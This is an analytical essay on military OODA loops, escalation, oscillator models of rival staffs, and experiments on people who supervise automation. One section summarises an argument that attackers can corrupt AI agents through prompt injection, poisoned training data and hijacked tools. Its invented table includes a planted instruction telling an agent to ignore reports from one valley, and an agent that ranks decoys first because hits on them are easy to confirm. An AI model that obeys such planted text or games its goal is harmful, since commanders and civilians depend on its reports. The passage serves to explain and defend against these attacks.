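A long chain of command seems to offer protection, because each level can catch what the one below has missed. Take 1,000 errors made at the bottom, and let the crew's own checks, the theatre headquarters and the government each catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them. If the checks are independent, the crew misses 200, the headquarters misses 40 of those, and the government misses eight:

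0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

If all three levels rely on the same faulty picture, the 200 errors that the crew misses are the ones the picture hides, and the other two levels may miss them too. Up to 20 per cent of the errors then survive, 25 times as many as before. A fourth level that relied on the same picture might catch none of them.

| How the checks are related | Errors that survive, of 1,000 |
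|---|---|
| All three independent | 8 |
| Independent, except that the picture hides one in ten of the crew's missed errors from everyone | 27 |
| Two share a picture, the third has its own source | 40 |
| All three share a picture | up to 200 |

If everyone misses the same 20 of the 1,000 errors, the number that survive more than triples. Adding one separate source of information removes most of the errors that survive in the worst case. General Gavish had such a source in 1967, when he listened to his units' radio networks.

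Requiring a human to approve each strike does not by itself add an independent check. In 2003, US Patriot crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems and shot down two friendly aircraft (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019).

### Through the opponent

After the strike on the crane, the neighbouring state switches on its air-defence radars. Software at the theatre headquarters classifies this as preparation for an attack and recommends moving aircraft closer to the border. The neighbour sees the aircraft and puts its missile crews on alert. An officer who now checks the software's warning will find that the neighbour really is preparing to fight, so the check will not reveal that the warning was wrong when it was issued.

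Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways this can begin. In accidental escalation, a state takes an escalatory action it did not intend, for instance because a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, it intends the act but does not know that it crosses a line the opponent cares about, as when the headquarters moves its aircraft. They also describe catalytic escalation, in which a third party hacks one side's weapons and uses them to attack the other. If the fighting is moving fast, the victim has little time to work out who was responsible before it has to respond.

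An opponent can also deliberately feed a machine false observations. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), the computer-security writers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan apply Boyd's loop to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. They argue that an attacker can corrupt every step of the loop. The military examples in the table are invented.

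| Step | How an attacker can corrupt it | Possible case in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Fake sensor signals, altered images, or instructions hidden in text that the agent reads | A captured document contains a line telling the agent to ignore reports from one valley |
| Orient | False examples planted in the training data, or misleading context | The model has learned to treat lorries with a certain painted mark as harmless |
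| Decide | Tampering with later training, or exploiting a badly chosen goal | The agent ranks decoys first because hits on them are easy to confirm |
| Act | Hijacked tools or altered output | A request for a drone also sends the unit's position to the enemy |

Hidden instructions work because a large language model, the kind of AI that processes text, receives its orders and its information in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection, and Schneier and Raghavan think it may be impossible to prevent in today's models. If an agent stores a record of its work and later summarises it, the summary may repeat the planted instruction and spread it to other agents. Each tool an agent uses also has its own loop, so one corrupted tool can pass false information to the loop that called it.

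They conclude that a loop's speed doesn't matter once an adversary controls its sensors and actuators, and that a faster loop leaves less time to verify anything. They think a designer can have any two of "fast, smart, secure", but not all three. Their essay is an argument about agents connected to the internet, and it reports no tests on military systems. A radar on a closed network is harder to deceive than such an agent, though jamming and stealth have long deceived radars. The argument applies more directly to decision-support software that reads news reports, intercepted messages and captured files.

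### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

These routes can combine. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why some systems will sooner or later have serious accidents even if each part is fairly reliable. As Scharre summarises the theory, the danger arises when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody has foreseen. Tight coupling means that each event quickly causes the next, leaving people little time or opportunity to notice a problem and improvise.

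The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. It began when a seal in the cooling system leaked and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but they needed a valve that someone had left closed. The operators did not know it was closed, because a repair tag for other equipment covered the valve's position light. Each fault was small, and the operators could not see how the faults combined.

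A theatre headquarters is complex in Perrow's sense if one database supplies the target list, the air-defence plan and the briefings for the government. A false entry then appears in all three, where it may look like three separate confirmations. The headquarters becomes tightly coupled if a new entry changes the target list, the list redirects aircraft, and the aircraft's reports update the database, all automatically. The daily meeting, which staff officers often regard as a delay, gives someone a chance to ask where a number came from. Software that eliminates the wait also removes that chance, unless its designers provide another.

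Perrow's theory predicts that such accidents will eventually happen, but not how soon. The risk on any given day depends heavily on the number of cycles. If each tactical cycle has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a serious chain of failures, a force that completes 72 cycles a day has a 0.7 per cent chance of at least one such chain that day. At 4,320 cycles a day, the chance is 35 per cent.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, disputes that such accidents are always "normal". Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery had failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they thought crews were unlikely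 to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

The Patriot system was complex and tightly coupled, but people understood the fault and could have prevented the failure. This objection narrows Perrow's claim without refuting it. An army can deal with a known defect by getting the warning and the correction to its crews in time, but it needs slack to deal with interactions that nobody has foreseen.

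### The flash-war argument

Scharre's best-known warning applies this reasoning to two automated forces facing each other. He calls the danger a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms helped drive down US share prices within minutes. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when a price moves too fast.

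Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worked out the argument in more detail, starting from the military value of speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events move faster than human reactions, but he conceded that a competitor's choices might strain this policy. If both sides do delegate, a crisis may bring two swarms (groups of drones that coordinate among themselves) close to each other. Each has to react to signs of an attack within a split second or risk destruction. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame could then start the shooting.

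Neither side can test this encounter beforehand because neither has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer note that similar things happen in civilian life. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other for weeks, until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book before one seller stepped in. Both programs may have worked as their owners intended, but their interaction produced the absurd price.

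An authority or owner can stop the process on an exchange or a website, but no such authority exists between states. Altmann and Sauer therefore conclude that automated forces could turn a crisis into a war, or a limited war into a larger one, before people understand what is happening. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania extends the comparison to decision-support systems, where a human still formally decides.

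Horowitz and colleagues describe another way autonomous weapons could affect the strategic level, even without runaway algorithms. If these weapons speed up a conventional war, leaders may fear losing it before they realise they are losing. A nuclear-armed government in that position might put its nuclear forces on alert, let field commanders decide whether to use them, or automate part of the launch process. Each step might seem prudent to that government, but it leaves less time to correct a false alarm.

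### How speed multiplies growth

Whether speed makes a clash larger depends on how each exchange compares with the one before. In an invented clash, both sides fire in every exchange. Each wants only to match what the other fired last time, but its sensors overestimate that by 10 per cent, so each exchange is 10 per cent stronger than the last. Commanders on both sides review the situation every six hours. Between reviews, the strength of the exchanges is multiplied by

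g^(R/T)

where g is the growth factor from one exchange to the next (here 1.1), R the time between reviews and T the time per exchange.

| | One exchange an hour | One exchange every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between reviews | 6 | 36 |
| Strength at the next review, if each is 10 per cent stronger | 1.8 times | 31 times |
| Strength at the next review, if each is 10 per cent weaker | 53 per cent | 2 per cent |

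When exchanges occur hourly, a clash grows 1.8-fold between reviews, and commanders can still decide what to do about it. If exchanges occur every ten minutes, the clash escalates into a different kind of war before the next review. Commanders would then have to review the situation every hour to hold the growth between reviews to 1.8-fold.

If each exchange is weaker than the last, a faster pace means the clash has almost died out by the time anyone reviews it. The total number of missiles fired is the same, but they arrive sooner. Speed therefore magnifies the forces' existing tendency to escalate or de-escalate. Small changes in the growth rate also matter. If each exchange is 2 per cent larger than the last, instead of 10 per cent, exchanges ten minutes apart only double in size over six hours.

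Commanders can set part of g in advance, for example by ordering automated units to answer with less force than they believe they have received. If they order 10 per cent less and the sensors overestimate by 10 per cent, the force used falls by 1 per cent with each exchange. If the sensors overestimate by 20 per cent, it grows by 8 per cent with each exchange despite the order.

### What could stop the growth

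The formula has no upper limit, but missile stocks and flight times would limit escalation on a battlefield. Nothing comparable stopped the textbook's price from reaching $23.7 million. If each side fired ten missiles in the last exchange before a review, 36 further exchanges at 10 per cent growth would use nearly 3,300 missiles per side. A side with 600 would run out during the twentieth exchange, after three hours and 20 minutes. Aircraft that need 40 minutes to reach their targets also cannot deliver a new strike every ten minutes unless others are already in the air.

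However, running out of missiles ends the growth only after 600 have landed, and it may frighten the side that runs out first. Horowitz and colleagues think that a nuclear-armed state facing conventional defeat may be more inclined to threaten or use nuclear weapons. A clash can also be dangerous without growing for long. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a single autonomous strike could hit a theatre command system linked to the enemy's nuclear command.

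Other objections concern politics. *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that AI alone is unlikely to transform strategy, but that it will reinforce the destabilising effects of existing weapons. Much depends, it argues, on what governments believe the technology can do. On this view, AI is a secondary cause of escalation, and two governments that do not want to fight have good reason to stop after the first exchange. Horowitz and colleagues found no known case of an accidental war, and note that accidents have often raised tensions between states without leading to escalation.

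Altmann and Sauer reply that restraint has depended on time. During the Cold War, both the United States and the Soviet Union received false warnings of nuclear attack. People had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles and several hours to check a warning of bombers. The good record of restraint comes from systems that allowed that much time, so it is weak evidence about forces that react within seconds. It does show that people will often doubt an alarm if they get the chance.

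Automation might also give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software that sorts sensor data quickly could reassure a government that no surprise attack is under way. They add that automation that gives leaders more time when one side has it may do harm when both sides use it to react at machine speed. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the runaway interaction they fear does not arise if only one side has autonomous weapons.

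The Forge, an Australian defence website, reports another argument against the warning, which is that autonomous weapons do not escalate conflicts because they put fewer soldiers at risk. A government that loses a drone but no pilot may feel less pressure to retaliate. Altmann and Sauer, however, see a danger in this, because a government that risks no soldiers may find it easier to start a fight.

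The flash-war argument links the tactical level to the strategic one, but it rests on analogy and reasoning, since no two automated forces have yet fought each other in the way it describes. The reasoning shows that such a clash could develop faster than its commanders could respond, but not how likely that is, because nobody knows g for real forces, and g may change as soon as a government intervenes.

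Intervening takes time too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre asked how anyone would end a war that was happening at superhuman speed. A government that chooses restraint still has to get the order to its units. If that takes two hours and there is an exchange every ten minutes, another 12 rounds take place in the meantime. If each round is 10 per cent stronger than the last, the strikes roughly triple in strength. The opponent may already have heard the offer of a ceasefire, and then has to decide whether those last strikes resulted from a delay or a deception.

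## Mathematical models of rival decision cycles, and the dispute over whether the cycle fits strategy

A government trying to end a fast clash competes with its opponent over timing. Boyd held that the side that gets inside its adversary's loop gains the advantage, but he gave no way to calculate how far ahead a side can get or how the attempt affects its own cohesion. Alexander Kalloniatis, Mathew Zuparic and colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have tried to calculate both, using equations that other researchers have applied to rhythmic applause. Their models describe staffs that repeat the same loop at similar speeds, and military writers disagree about whether a campaign works this way.

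### Decision-makers as oscillators

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, and its phase is the point it has reached in that cycle. The Kuramoto model, which the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto proposed in 1975, describes many oscillators that influence one another through a network. Slides from the International C2 Institute (2019) trace its use for command to a 2008 conference. In this use, the model represents each member of a staff as an oscillator whose phase is that person's position on the OODA loop. An officer at 0 degrees is starting to observe, and one at 180 degrees is starting to decide.

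Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, set two such staffs, Blue and Red, against each other. A member i of Blue moves round the loop at the speed

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) + ζ Σₖ Mᵢₖ sin(ρₖ + φ − θᵢ)

The first sum covers i's colleagues and the second covers i's opponents. Red's members follow the same equation with the sides exchanged.

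| Symbol | Meaning in a headquarters |
|---|---|
| θᵢ, θⱼ | The step of the loop that member i, or colleague j, has reached |
| ωᵢ | How fast member i would go round the loop if left alone |
| Bᵢⱼ | 1 if i and j deal with each other, otherwise 0 |
| σ | How strongly colleagues adjust to one another's progress |
| ρₖ | The step that opponent k has reached |
| Mᵢₖ | 1 if i faces opponent k, otherwise 0 |
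| ζ | How strongly members respond to the opponents they face |
| φ | How far ahead of its opponents Blue tries to stay |

The sine term makes an officer speed up when a colleague is ahead and slow down when the colleague is behind. The pull is strongest when the two are a quarter of a cycle apart and disappears when they are exactly half a cycle apart. The disappearance at half a cycle comes from the shape of the sine curve, and there is no obvious reason to expect it in real staff officers.

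In this model, each side aims to keep its own members in step and to stay ahead of the other side. Kalloniatis and Zuparic measure how closely a side's members are in step using the order parameter, a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if everyone is at the same point on the loop and 0 if they are spread evenly around it. If three of four officers are at one point and the fourth is directly opposite, it is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

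### How far ahead a side can get

In Kalloniatis and Zuparic's main example, each side has 21 members. Blue is a strict hierarchy, with one commander, four subordinates and 16 people below them. Each of those 16 faces one member of Red. Red is a random network with 77 internal links, compared with Blue's 20. To represent discipline and training, Kalloniatis and Zuparic made Blue's internal ties 16 times as strong as Red's. When left alone, Red's members go through the decision cycle nearly 10 per cent faster on average than Blue's.

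If both sides stay in step internally and only Blue seeks a lead, the 42 equations reduce approximately to one. With α for the lead that Blue actually has, it can be written as

dα/dt = (Blue's average speed − Red's average speed) + 2a cos(φ/2) sin(φ/2 − α)

where a is ζ times the share of members who face an opponent, here about 0.3. The lead stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. If the two sides were equally fast, α would settle at φ/2, so Blue would get half of the lead it sought. This is because Blue pulls towards a lead of φ while Red pulls equally hard towards no lead at all. Red's greater speed costs Blue a little more.

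The factor cos(φ/2) measures how firmly the two sides hold each other in position. It shrinks to zero as Blue raises φ toward half a cycle. The following figures come from the reduced equation, converted into hours by assuming a full cycle takes a day.

| Lead Blue seeks | Lead Blue gets |
|---|---|
| 2.4 h | 0.9 h |
| 6.0 h | 2.6 h |
| 9.8 h | 3.8 h |
| 11.3 h | 1.9 h |
| 11.4 h | No stable lead |

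Blue gets its largest lead, roughly one sixth of a cycle, by seeking a lead of about 9.8 hours. If it seeks more, its actual lead shrinks. When Kalloniatis and Zuparic ran the full set of equations, the two sides stayed locked together when Blue sought the equivalent of 11.3 hours, but not 11.4. At 11.4 hours, Blue slipped a full cycle behind Red, locked on again for a while, and then slipped once more.

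A commander could not use these hours as they stand, because they depend on invented values for speeds, ties and links. The diminishing return is more general and arises whenever one side tries to pull ahead while the other tries to stay level, as long as each responds to the other as the equation assumes.

### When a staff falls out of step

A side can also lose cohesion by reacting too strongly to its rival. In a second experiment, each side tried to stay an eighth of a cycle ahead of the other, and Kalloniatis and Zuparic gradually raised ζ, the strength of the two sides' response to each other. The 16 Red members who faced Blue stayed in step among themselves and moved closer to Blue. The other five drifted apart, and once ζ passed about 4.2, more than eight times the strength of Red's internal ties, they no longer kept a fixed distance from the rest. The equivalent in a real force would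 be front-line units that react so closely to the enemy that the staff behind them no longer know what the units are doing.

Early versions of the model left out what the decisions were for, as *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) points out. Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, added a battle. Each side starts with 2,100 units of strength, and its fire has the effect

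weapon effectiveness × order parameter × (1 + sin α)/2

where α is now that side's own lead. A force whose members are in step and a quarter of a cycle ahead fights at full effect. If it is level with its rival it fights at half effect, and if it is a quarter of a cycle behind it does no damage at all.

Red, the better-connected side, won for a wider range of strategies. Much depended on whether losses impaired decision-making. In one run, Blue sought a lead of an eighth of a cycle and Red a twelfth, and Blue won as long as losses had no effect on either staff. Ahern and colleagues then assumed that a side losing strength also becomes less able to follow its rival's decisions. Blue stayed narrowly ahead for most of the battle, but Red's denser network kept its members better synchronized as both sides weakened, and Red eventually overtook and destroyed Blue.

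They also tried the opposite assumption, that a side under pressure concentrates harder on its rival. Many battles then ended in stalemate. When both sides sought a lead of a quarter of a cycle, Red focused on Blue after taking losses, which broke up Red's own coordination and made its fire nearly ineffective. The result changed with how the staffs divided their attention between colleagues and the enemy, even though weapons and natural speeds stayed the same.

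*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Decision Making* (2023) goes further and looks for strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning, but again for a single stylised case.

### Leaders, front-line units and a neutral party

Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, came closer to representing levels of command. They divided each side into five "strategic" members, or leaders, and 16 "tactical" ones, and added a neutral group, Green. Blue's leaders deal with Green's leaders, while Blue's tactical members confront Red's. They had in mind Afghanistan after 2001, where NATO forces fought the Taliban while training Afghans to take over security.

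As Blue's tactical members sought a larger lead over Red, Blue could reach its greatest advantage over Red while falling behind Green, even though Green was not trying to get ahead of anyone. Blue's tactical choice against Red had therefore changed its leaders' position relative to Green. Zuparic and colleagues found only a very narrow range of settings in which Blue was ahead of both and Green was ahead of Red. They add that Blue might accept being behind Green to win its trust.

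The model lacks time-scale separation, the main feature of nested cycles, even though this result looks like an effect passing from the tactical to the strategic level. Zuparic and colleagues drew the natural speeds of Blue's and Red's leaders from the same range as those of the tactical members, and gave all of Green one speed, so the leaders' loops are no slower than the loops below them.

The measure of cohesion, the order parameter, has the same limitation. If a battalion replans every two hours and its companies replan every 30 minutes, each company completes four loops in the time the battalion completes one, so the company and the battalion are usually at different steps. Nested command should work this way, yet it would count as poor coordination by this measure. The oscillator models therefore give evidence about people working at one tempo, even where some of those people are labelled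 "strategic".

### What the models assume, and one set of real data

Most of the numbers in these models were chosen for illustration. Zuparic and colleagues call their networks "simplified caricatures" of military, terrorist and civilian structures. Other simulations of rival OODA loops have the same weakness. Lu and colleagues simulated a tank battle in which they assumed that the side with fewer tanks would take longer to decide. With 700 tanks against 200, they set the smaller side's decision time at ten times the larger side's.

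Kalloniatis, McLennan-Smith and Roberts (2020), in *Modelling distributed decision-making in Command and Control using stochastic network synchronisation*, used data from a military headquarters whose staff had to keep up a 24-hour battle rhythm. An earlier study had mapped who communicated with whom, and through which information systems, in routine work and in a crisis scenario. Kalloniatis and colleagues adjusted their model until the routine network stayed synchronised, as observers had reported the staff did. They then switched to the crisis network and added random jumps forward round the loop, because experienced people under time pressure tend to skip steps.

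The crisis placed heavy demands for information on some of the staff in the model, which made the staff more likely to fall out of step with one another. This finding could help a headquarters identify overloaded posts before a crisis. But the model was matched to observations of routine work, and the loss of coordination in a crisis is only a prediction. The study also doesn't model an enemy, so it cannot show whether one side can get ahead of another. McLennan-Smith's doctoral thesis, *On the Simulation of Stochastic Processes and Noise Driven Synchronisation Models* (2019), treats the headquarters staff and the contest between Blue and Red in separate chapters.

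A more basic question is whether a phase corresponds to anything in a headquarters. Dekker (2017), in *C2 and the Kuramoto Model*, argues that a modeller has to show by testing that each term matches something real. For example, oscillators in a large ring can settle into permanent disagreement, but he knows of no military equivalent, so nobody should redesign a headquarters to avoid rings.

Dekker himself uses the Kuramoto model without the OODA loop. The difference between two units' phases represents the conflict between their plans. He tested this in a separate combat simulation, in which eight infantry fighting vehicles, supported by eight artillery units, had to cross an area held by 40 enemy units. He ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of six communication networks. In the networks that synchronised best in the Kuramoto model, the vehicles also agreed most often about which of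 them was leading.

In the two networks that a single broken node could split, an average of 4.42 vehicles got across, compared with 5.46 in the better-connected ones. Dekker concludes that short paths and several alternative routes help units agree. But his test compares one simulation with another, and he says it does not support the version in which a phase is a position on the OODA loop.

### A duel or a campaign

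Owen Daniels, in an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, objects that the loop fits a duel but not a campaign. A fighter pilot has one opponent and sees the result of a turn within seconds. At theatre level, an air operations centre has five or more daily orders in hand, each at a different point of the loop, so the centre has no single phase that an enemy could be ahead of.

*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) makes a related objection. It accepts the loop as a theory of winning and losing, but finds it inadequate as a design for a command system because the loop leaves out planning, delays and the criteria for stopping. A designer who works from the loop alone will therefore tend to treat speed as the goal.

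Boyd's defenders can answer that he never meant the loop as a timetable. When a headquarters is handling five orders at once, events can still make its understanding of the enemy out of date, whatever stage each order has reached. This defends Boyd's idea but not the oscillator models, which depend on a single measurable phase.

One small survey suggests that practitioners are divided too. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) asked people with experience of military command about joint all-domain command and control, a US plan to connect the sensors of all the armed services across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace so that decisions that now take days take hours. One question was whether the OODA loop is a good metaphor for such operations.

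| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes | 7 |
| Possibly | 2 |
| No | 2 |
| Don't know | 1 |

One of the seven who said yes mentioned the theatre level, where Daniels's objection should apply most strongly. Of the two who said no, one preferred a network of nodes and links, and the other preferred the six-phase joint targeting cycle. But all 12 respondents worked for the same company, Sonalysts, which ran the survey to design a research environment for teams of people and AI. Five of them also said in some form that they did not know how teams in joint all-domain command are structured. The survey shows that experienced people disagree, but it is far too small to show which view is more common among officers.

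If the loop fits only tactical fights, a government might let machines run those fights and keep people in charge at higher levels. In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, James Johnson (2022) argues that limiting AI to tactical tasks will not contain its strategic effects. This is plausible because a rule about who may decide at each level does not control how those decisions then affect other levels. In the mistaken strike on the crane, the software only classified a lorry, but the consequences still reached a neighbouring state.

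Johnson's argument covers the whole chain of command, but it is theoretical and gives no way to estimate how often a tactical error reaches the strategic level or how much harm it does there. A government that restricts AI to tactical tasks may still prevent other errors, such as a flawed campaign plan written by software.

### The case for machine speed

Others expect the loop to matter more as machines take it over. Michael Raska, a defence scholar in Singapore, writes of future "super OODA loops". On this view, a force that requires a human to approve each action is at a structural disadvantage against one that does not, because waiting for approval delays every cycle. Training can shorten the delay only so far, and the enemy can plan around it.

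The harm from the delay depends on how soon the enemy's action takes effect. Suppose two missile batteries detect each other at the same moment. One is fully automatic and fires after five seconds. The other needs 40 more seconds for a human check, so it fires after 45.

| Flight time of the missiles | First missile hits the slower battery after | Slower battery fires after |
|---|---|---|
| 95 s | 100 s | 45 s |
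| 30 s | 35 s | 45 s |

At the longer range, the slower battery can still fire back despite the human check, and the check gives someone a chance to notice that the other battery belongs to an ally. At the shorter range, the slower battery is destroyed ten seconds before it can fire. The argument for machine speed is therefore strong in close combat and missile defence, where a human may not have time to approve each shot.

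The argument for removing human approval is much weaker at higher levels of command. If a commander takes ten minutes to approve an air tasking order that took 72 hours to prepare, the approval adds about 0.2 per cent to the time, so an enemy would gain almost nothing by skipping it. A government that spends a day deciding whether to extend a campaign gives its opponent more time, but it may also learn during that day that the reports it was about to act on were wrong.

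The two arguments are hard to reconcile at the lowest levels of command. Waiting for human approval puts a force at the greatest disadvantage in the shortest engagements, which also end before anyone more senior can intervene. Johnson's argument implies that a government cannot treat these engagements as purely tactical, but the advocates of speed consider it too risky to slow them all down.

### What depends on the loop

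Dekker's advice to give units short paths and alternative routes does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it concerns whether units agree on a plan. The warning about watching the enemy too closely is plausible for any staff with limited attention, but the evidence for it comes from equations in which people have a position on the loop. The figures for how large a lead Blue can hold make sense only if both sides have such a position.

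The oscillator models also cannot settle the argument about machine speed, because Kalloniatis and Zuparic assumed that a side gains nothing by repeatedly lapping its adversary, that is, by completing whole extra cycles. In their example, Blue seeks a lead of a quarter of a cycle, and the reduced equation gives a stable lead only while Blue's natural speed is less than about 1.8 times Red's. Above that, Blue begins to lap Red.

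In the battle model of Ahern and colleagues, a force that completes its decision cycle 60 times as fast as its enemy would be ahead half the time and behind half the time. The timing factor would average one half for both sides, so the faster force would gain almost no advantage from its extra speed. Boyd expected the slower enemy to become confused and lose the ability to respond. To represent this, a modeller would have to add a term for how much worse people decide when the situation keeps changing before they can respond, which only experiments with people can measure.

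## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

An operator who needs 40 seconds to stop a missile can use a 90-second intervention window, but the 40 seconds was an assumption. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people perform when they only supervise a machine that does the work. Some experiments test whether supervisors can take over when the machine breaks down, and others test whether they notice when a machine that seems to be working gives wrong advice.

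The older experiments mostly used students, simple simulations and software that followed fixed rules. Since 2025, researchers have also tested officer cadets and serving soldiers on tasks that resemble work with current military decision-support systems.

### Losing track while the machine works

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how automation affects it. They had people navigate with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, and then made the program fail. People with poorer awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control they had kept while the program was working made a large difference.

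This may happen because people watch less carefully, trust the program too much, get less feedback or lose their skills. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A crew member who steers a drone's camera to follow a lorry has to work out at every junction where it will go next. Someone who watches software steer the camera sees the same pictures without doing that work. If the lorry disappears from view, the person steering already has an idea of where to search, while the person watching has to form one. Automation can therefore lengthen the time a person needs to understand the situation, which uses up part of the intervention window.

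A 2014 meta-analysis, later discussed by the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which range from −1 (every increase in automation went with a lower score) to +1 (every increase went with a higher score).

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
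| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and worsen recovery. These figures measure how consistently the scores moved in one direction, not how far they moved, so nobody can convert them into extra seconds for an operator.

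The individual experiments also disagree. In the 1995 experiment, the amount of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both awareness and recovery. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared a wider range of arrangements in another simulated control task. They found that more automation went with better awareness (+0.60) and had almost no effect on recovery. More automation also went with a higher rated workload, perhaps because people had to keep track of what the computer was doing as well as the task.

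The meta-analysis sorted automation into four stages that closely resemble Boyd's loop: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation appeared to harm recovery most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation with recovery was −0.90 among the experiments that included this change, but only two of them measured recovery, so the figure is much less certain than it looks.

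If the result holds, a person who still chooses the action will be better prepared to take over when the automation fails. But they may still choose a crane lorry as a target if the software has mislabelled it as a launcher.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with a simulated weapon in which a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. These pilots responded faster to a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. Leaving the final step to a human therefore seems to keep the human more alert, at least in a simulator.

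Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. Like Perrow, they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not hold for complex ones. Research on drivers lends some support to their caution. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings even for this everyday task. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

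People can also lose situation awareness when they work manually. In older tests by Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, experienced US naval officers using the standard shipboard systems of the time sometimes lost it during demanding peacekeeping scenarios. A fair test of automation has to compare its supervisors with officers like these rather than with a standard of perfect awareness.

### Wrong advice about a missile

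In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve up to 128 missiles, and if a new target appeared, the controller would have to pick one to send there. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to send.

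Sixty-four engineering students received about an hour and a half of training, and then a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile twice, once with a computer's recommendations and once without. The recommendations were small circles, shaded darker for missiles that better suited the target. Half of the students also received intelligence in their briefing that the computer could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

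Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations. Having them accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in decision time that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.374). Overall, the recommendations made no significant difference to how often students chose correctly, but students made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024).

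Students who received wrong advice took no longer on average to decide than those who received good advice, although they could have noticed that the recommendation conflicted with the briefing and stopped to think. A commander who measured only decision speed would have seen no sign of a problem.

Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not prove the aid caused the mistakes. The students also worked on paper and had nothing at stake. Still, the result affected the next prototype. Its software did the laborious search for missiles that could reach the new target, a task it could do well, but did not recommend one.

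In another older experiment, which Cummings and Guerlain cite, pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Compared with having no advice, they did better with correct advice and worse with incorrect advice. The researchers who ran the experiment recommended that displays show the state of the aircraft and not tell the pilot what to do unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

### Several drones for each supervisor

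A supervisor with several drones may be too busy with one to notice what another is doing. Cummings and Mitchell studied people who each supervised several simulated drones. Overloaded operators managed the work in two quite different ways, with varying success. Operators also showed signs of automation bias under management by exception, the machine version of command by negation.

Queueing theory explains why adding one more drone can suddenly make a manageable job impossible. Let S be the time a supervisor needs for each check, and ρ the share of their time that checks take up. If requests arrive at random and the supervisor handles them in order, the average time from a request to an answer is

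S + ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

In a hypothetical case, the operator has a 90-second window to stop a missile and needs 40 seconds to do it. Each drone requests a check once every four minutes on average.

| Drones | Share of time spent on checks | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 44 s |
| 2 | 33% | 50 s |
| 3 | 50% | 60 s |
| 4 | 67% | 80 s |
| 5 | 83% | 140 s |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

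With five drones, the operator is idle a sixth of the time, yet the average answer comes 50 seconds too late. The average answer comes in time with four drones, but many individual answers are still late. If a designer plans for an operator to be busy most of the time, the operator will therefore have little chance of intervening in time.

Combat is likely to be worse than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that each drone needs help independently, but an enemy attack or a loss of satellite navigation can affect all of them at once. Supervisors also have other work. In a later Tomahawk simulation, Cummings gave the controller a map of missiles and targets on one side, and retargeting decisions and messages on the other. A controller who is answering a question from headquarters cannot give full attention to a missile.

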